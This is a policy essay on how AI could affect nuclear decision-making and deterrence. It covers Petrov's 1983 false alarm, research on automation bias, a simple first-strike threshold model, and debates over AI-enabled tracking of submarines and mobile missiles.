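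Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a real version of this problem on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

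Petrov had information that the satellite system did not take into account. In the made-up example, if a second, independent sensor of the same quality should detect an attack but does not, the chance of attack falls from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. Petrov's knowledge of what an American attack would look like gave him a similar reason to doubt the alarm. A modern system could also use such information, so the case does not prove that only a person could have judged the alarm correctly.

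The incident is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm as well. He later said he had been far from certain. The case does support keeping some people and sensors independent of the main warning system. The Arms Control Association recommends a "firebreak" of this kind, in which a person must transfer the early-warning system's output to the separate system that authorizes nuclear use.

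### Do people defer to machines?

The experimental evidence is less alarming than Erskine and Miller's account but does not refute it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many politicians may belong to the group that knows a little. But the participants were members of the public doing a short task with no lives at stake, so the results may not apply to a cabinet in a crisis.

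Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who took part in Erskine's project, studied people closer to the decision by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. Erskine and Miller call the results the first experimental evidence of their kind. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features, so it was not blind deference. But their survey answers may be a poor guide to how they would act with six minutes to respond to an alarm.

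The philosopher Karina Vold, another contributor, argues that decision-support software could improve judgment. Human advisers have many biases of their own, and they get tired and frightened. Software might narrow and rank commanders' options, help them picture a complex situation, and offset fatigue and emotion. Vold sets out only the possible benefits and leaves readers to weigh them against the risks.

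Vold is right that the fair comparison is with real leaders, who are often poor judges. But Vold counts narrowing the options as a benefit, and that is almost exactly what Kimball fears. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers first talked mostly about air strikes, and the naval blockade gained support over several days of argument. A tool that ranked the early options well might have helped them choose the best air strike before the blockade gained support. Software that added options or generated objections to the favored one would avoid this problem and leave more of the thinking to people.

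### Eighteen agencies and their machines

Erskine and Miller finally ask whether there will be a single loop. The American intelligence community consists of 18 civilian and military organizations with a combined annual budget of more than $100 billion. Many of them are rivals, and Erskine and Miller quote a Washington insider who says that the National Security Agency "won't work with anybody". If each organization builds its own AI tools, a president could receive several conflicting machine assessments during a crisis, or a bland compromise between them. Erskine and Miller base this forecast on how these organizations behave and give no example of it happening with AI.

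Conflicting assessments may be the better outcome, because disagreement between machines would at least warn a president that the evidence was uncertain. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented from the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but its dissent had too little influence.

False agreement could do more harm. In the made-up example, a second alarm from an independent system would raise the probability that an attack is under way from 9 percent to about 99 percent. If both systems shared a flaw, the second alarm could add no information but would look just as convincing. Agencies that buy models from the same few companies may well share flaws. As Erskine and Miller's article went to press, the Pentagon announced a department-wide AI platform that would include Google's Gemini. Eighteen organizations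 could each keep a human in the loop while all relying on the same underlying model.

### If the systems are very capable

Much of Erskine and Miller's case for caution rests on their view that language models predict the next symbol without seeking truth, and only appear to deliberate, understand or reflect. They argue that it is wrong to say models sometimes make things up, because "they always make things up" and the result sometimes happens to match reality.

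This describes how a model produces text, but it is a poor guide to how reliable the text will be. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to checkable problems, so accuracy does shape the result. Chess programs can beat grandmasters even though they, too, do not deliberate as people do.

Governments still have good reason to be careful. In September 2025 Shanahan judged even the more advanced language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for work such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have improved quickly since then, but a year later Kimball wrote that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong. This would matter most in a crisis, when a leader needs to know whether an assessment is a finding or a guess.

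But if later systems overcome these faults and assess threats better than any human adviser, Erskine and Miller's claim that leaders would be trusting a mere imitation of judgment would be much weaker. Deferring to better judgment is often sensible, and a leader who overruled the system on instinct might cause the disaster. A good system would also report the probability of an attack, such as 9 percent, instead of simply sounding an alarm.

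Their other concerns would remain even if AI systems became more reliable. A government has to justify going to war to its citizens and to other states, and they cannot examine a justification that amounts to "the system is usually right". Better systems could make human checking worse, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one and lose the skill to find it. A reliable record on checkable problems also would not settle whether a particular war was avoidable, since nobody can run the crisis again. Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to the project, proposes training decision makers and reorganizing the settings they work in so that someone questions the group's view. That advice would hold however good the software became, but following it takes time, which is scarcest in the crises where a government would need it most.

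## AI, vulnerable nuclear forces and the incentive to strike first

Erskine and Miller describe in their 2026 article how AI could push a government toward using nuclear weapons even if its leaders never asked a machine for advice. AI may change the nuclear balance, or only what leaders believe about it, and either could change their decisions. A government that thinks it can find its rival's missiles may want to exploit the advantage. A rival that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire them early.

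This part of the joint argument is the closest to Miller's own essays, which argue that survivable forces remove the advantage of striking first. Erskine and Miller name four ways AI could restore that advantage: tracking mobile missiles, detecting submarines, hacking nuclear command networks, and making conventional weapons more dangerous to nuclear forces. They give each about a sentence, so most of the evidence has to come from other writers.

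### How vulnerability lowers the threshold

A simple model with made-up numbers shows why vulnerability matters. Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike first or wait. Striking first costs it F, because some enemy weapons will survive and retaliate. Being struck first costs it S. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If the government puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting has an expected cost of p × S, and striking first looks better when

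p × S > F, or p > F/S

Let S be 100. If F is 80, the government should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If better tracking lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons before launch, F might fall to 40 and the threshold to 40 percent, although neither side's intentions have changed.

The lower threshold makes false alarms more dangerous. If the chance of an attack seemed to be 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the imaginary warning system in the previous section would raise it to about 50 percent, so the alarm would be as likely to be false as true. The government would wait if F were 80, but it would strike if F were 40.

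F, the expected loss from striking first, can fall substantially even if a disarming strike is unreliable. Suppose a first strike has a 60 percent chance of destroying all the opponent's nuclear forces, with a loss of 10, and a 40 percent chance of failing and bringing full retaliation, with a loss of 100. Then F is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Striking would be reckless when an attack seems unlikely, but in this model it is better than waiting once the leader thinks an attack is more than 46 percent likely.

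The threatened side's threshold can fall too. If its weapons are easy to destroy, being struck first harms it more, because it loses its means of retaliating or bargaining. If its own F is 80, raising S from 100 to 160 would cut its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5.

AI that protects forces has the opposite effect. If better concealment and decoys raise the attacker's F to 100, the threshold reaches 1 and the attacker never gains by striking first. Better warning does not change the threshold, but it lowers p when no attack is coming, as the second sensor did in the previous section.

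The model treats p as fixed, but in Schelling's reciprocal fear each side's estimate depends on the other's, so lower thresholds would themselves make an attack seem more likely. It also allows only two choices, when a real government could disperse its forces or call the other government. It accounts for leaders' horror at killing millions of people only if F includes it. It also leaves out the pressure to act now that a government may feel if it expects its forces to be more vulnerable next year. Nobody can measure F or S for a real crisis, so the model is useful only for showing whether a change strengthens or weakens the incentive to strike first.

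### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help navies find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and satellite radar images of a wake.

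The best recent evidence suggests that AI will make missile submarines only a little easier to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, a study in the journal that Miller edits, examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, improved detection, and the gains were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Ocean warming may also make submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

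Others expect faster change. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that the oceans might become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, as AI moves from assisting the search for submarines to directing it. But such a search would also depend on hardware. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well.

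An attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at about the same time, because a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attacker had a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, independently of the others. Its chance of sinking all ten would be only about 60 percent.

The one period of partial vulnerability was from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. It is somewhat reassuring that no first strike followed, but Winter-Levy says the US advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, so the period is not evidence of what a government would do with a larger one.

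Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can also use new sensors to protect its submarines from whatever is trying to follow them. This may especially help Russia and China, because their submarines generally stay near home, where they are easier to guard.

### Mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks look more exposed. Russia and China rely on them heavily, moving them between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is good at sorting through such data, and it can be trained on the many pictures of the launchers from military parades.

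Speed matters to the attacker because the area where a mobile launcher could be grows quickly. If the launcher drives at speed v for time t after a satellite last saw it, that area is up to π(vt)². At 60 kilometers an hour, it is about 2,800 square kilometers after half an hour, but only 79 after five minutes. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so these figures are upper limits. Published models of such attacks usually assume the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Because the attacker has a limited number of warheads, shrinking the area could make an otherwise impossible attack feasible.

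The same formula shows why some simple defenses work. A launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. Lalwani adds other cheap measures, such as netting over roads and decoy trucks. In a crisis the defender could also attack satellites, though that would be provocative.

Horowitz stresses that destroying a launcher takes more than finding it. Someone must pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon must get there. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and faster analysis doesn't shorten the flight. AI would threaten mobile missiles much more if it also guided weapons that were launched from nearby or could change course on the way.

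Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and start an arms race. They also say that such technologies could make arsenals more survivable by improving communications and warning and by providing new ways to deceive an enemy.

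### Command networks and conventional weapons

A government might try to stop its rival's missiles without finding them, by disrupting the systems that order their launch. Military planners call this a "left of launch" attack because it comes before the launch on a timeline. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the weapons.

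An attacker would struggle to be confident that such an attack would work. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and nuclear states build in backups that run on different software and frequencies. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret target. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

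Cyber operations could still cause a war even if they disarmed no one. An attacker would probably need to keep access to a network for a long time to be ready to disrupt it. If the other side discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it might think a first strike was starting and act while its orders could still get through.

Conventional weapons create a similar ambiguity. Better AI for finding and hitting targets would add to the threat from conventional missiles that Miller described in 2020. In an example from Stanford's Herbert Lin in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an AI system has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons but also support nuclear forces. The side that loses the satellites may see a strategic threat, even though neither side uses AI in its nuclear command system.

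Horowitz suggests that a government afraid of losing a conventional war at machine speed might adopt a riskier nuclear posture, such as launching on warning, before enemy warheads arrive, or giving field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He also offers the counterargument that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat.

Erskine and Miller do not list missile defense, although it is important in Miller's account of the Cold War. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do, and they doubt that AI will make it work against a large arsenal. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but an adversary could disguise its missile tests to corrupt the data the system learns from. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors.

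### Doubt that restrains and doubt that frightens

Erskine and Miller accept that AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future to make nuclear forces vulnerable enough to invite a disarming strike. They expect a smaller effect. Leaders may become less sure that enough of their weapons would survive, even if most would. Erskine and Miller call this "destabilizing uncertainty", a phrase they take from a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

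This limit fits the technical evidence well, but uncertainty can also prevent a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in the interview that defenders only need to create enough doubt to make an attacker hesitate. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such a system against the real arsenal without starting a war.

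An attacker needs to be almost certain of finding all of the defender's nuclear forces, but the defender may be alarmed by a modest chance of losing its deterrent. The early result is probably an arms race, in which the defender builds more missiles and decoys and the attacker builds more sensors. This harms one part of strategic stability without immediately giving either side a reason to strike. The danger grows if the defender adopts a policy of launching on warning, because its leaders would then have very little time to recognize a false alarm.

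AI may also make nuclear forces harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by improving military deception. If Geist is right, AI would help nuclear deterrence survive. Geist also co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper that Miller cited for the opposite worry. The two arguments are compatible, since AI could modestly improve tracking before it improves deception enough to cancel that gain.

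### Posture, timing and confidence

Benjamin Zala, who contributed to Erskine's project, thinks it is a mistake to examine AI on its own. According to ANU's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Zala, governments need to consider it alongside the growing importance of strategic non-nuclear capabilities, such as precise conventional missiles that can threaten nuclear forces. Zala shares Erskine and Miller's concern about first-strike incentives, and they discuss many of the same mechanisms. But he wants to separate the risks that AI poses, and he gives more attention to how it might restore stability. Separating the risks is useful because a ban on AI in launch decisions would not address the threat from conventional missiles that can destroy silos.

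Lin also accepts that AI combined with advanced sensors could endanger submarines and make a disarming strike more likely. But he argues that the effect of AI depends on a country's whole nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. Missiles in fixed silos, for instance, are easy to find, so their owner may plan to launch them on warning of an attack. An error in an AI warning system could then start a war. A country without silo missiles would have less reason to launch quickly. Britain has no silo missiles, but all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its entire deterrent.

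Erskine and Miller quote Lin's point with approval but do not apply it to particular countries in their list of mechanisms. Lin is also much more pessimistic than they are about international rules, because a government could disguise the purpose of its code even from on-site inspectors. If Lin is right, the arms control that Miller credits with calming the Cold War would be hard to repeat for AI itself, though governments could still limit the launchers and interceptors that AI supports.

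Horowitz agrees that AI-enabled tracking could undermine confidence in second-strike forces and create pressure to strike first. But he doubts that it will, and he thinks writers on AI too often assume that governments will behave foolishly. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reasons to be cautious.

Horowitz also argues that trust in a new technology changes over time. During early hype, people trust it more than it deserves. After accidents and disappointments they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes to match its real performance. The early period is the most dangerous for the nuclear balance, because a leader who wrongly believed that an AI system had found the enemy's missiles would act on a false estimate of F and might take risks that the true value did not justify. Horowitz admits that some technologies do not go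 through a period of hype and that there is almost no evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. The three stages are a reasonable guess, and a crisis could occur during the first.

Horowitz's main claim is that states confident in their second-strike forces will be less willing to use AI in dangerous ways. Vulnerable states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Erskine and Miller argue that AI might destroy that confidence. Together the two claims suggest a vicious circle in which one state's tracking makes another fear for its forces, and the frightened state automates its warning or retaliation. That state then becomes more likely to make the kind of error that worries Erskine and Miller elsewhere in their article.

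In 2025, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues published "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Erskine and Miller cite the article when they acknowledge that AI's net effect need not be negative, but they think the risks deserve more attention because the worst outcome would be so terrible. The two positions are compatible, since a war can be improbable and still be worth a great deal of effort to prevent.

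A later RAND report, Burdette and colleagues' *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), advises the American military to use AI to exploit mass, deception and cyber resilience, among other things. The advice concerns future warfare in general, but deception and resilience would also make a disarming strike on nuclear forces harder.

### If progress outruns the countermeasures

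Most of the reassuring evidence assumes that defenders will have time to respond. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. The United States would not yet have sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines on its first deployment, but the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what the designers expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

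This is a thought experiment, and the paper gives no evidence that sensing will advance at that rate. But forecasts about AI have been badly wrong before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that it would take about 45 years to develop an algorithm that could do mathematical research. AI systems were doing it within a decade. Sanchez's confidence about the coming decades would be harder to justify if AI produced a kind of sensor that nobody has yet imagined.

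Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence rests. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also make an exception for very rapid progress, which Lalwani says "could really change the calculus". Even if the research took very little time, the leading state would still need time to build its new sensors and weapons and deploy them, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival would see some of these preparations and might decide that its best chance to use its missiles, or threaten to, was before the new system was ready.
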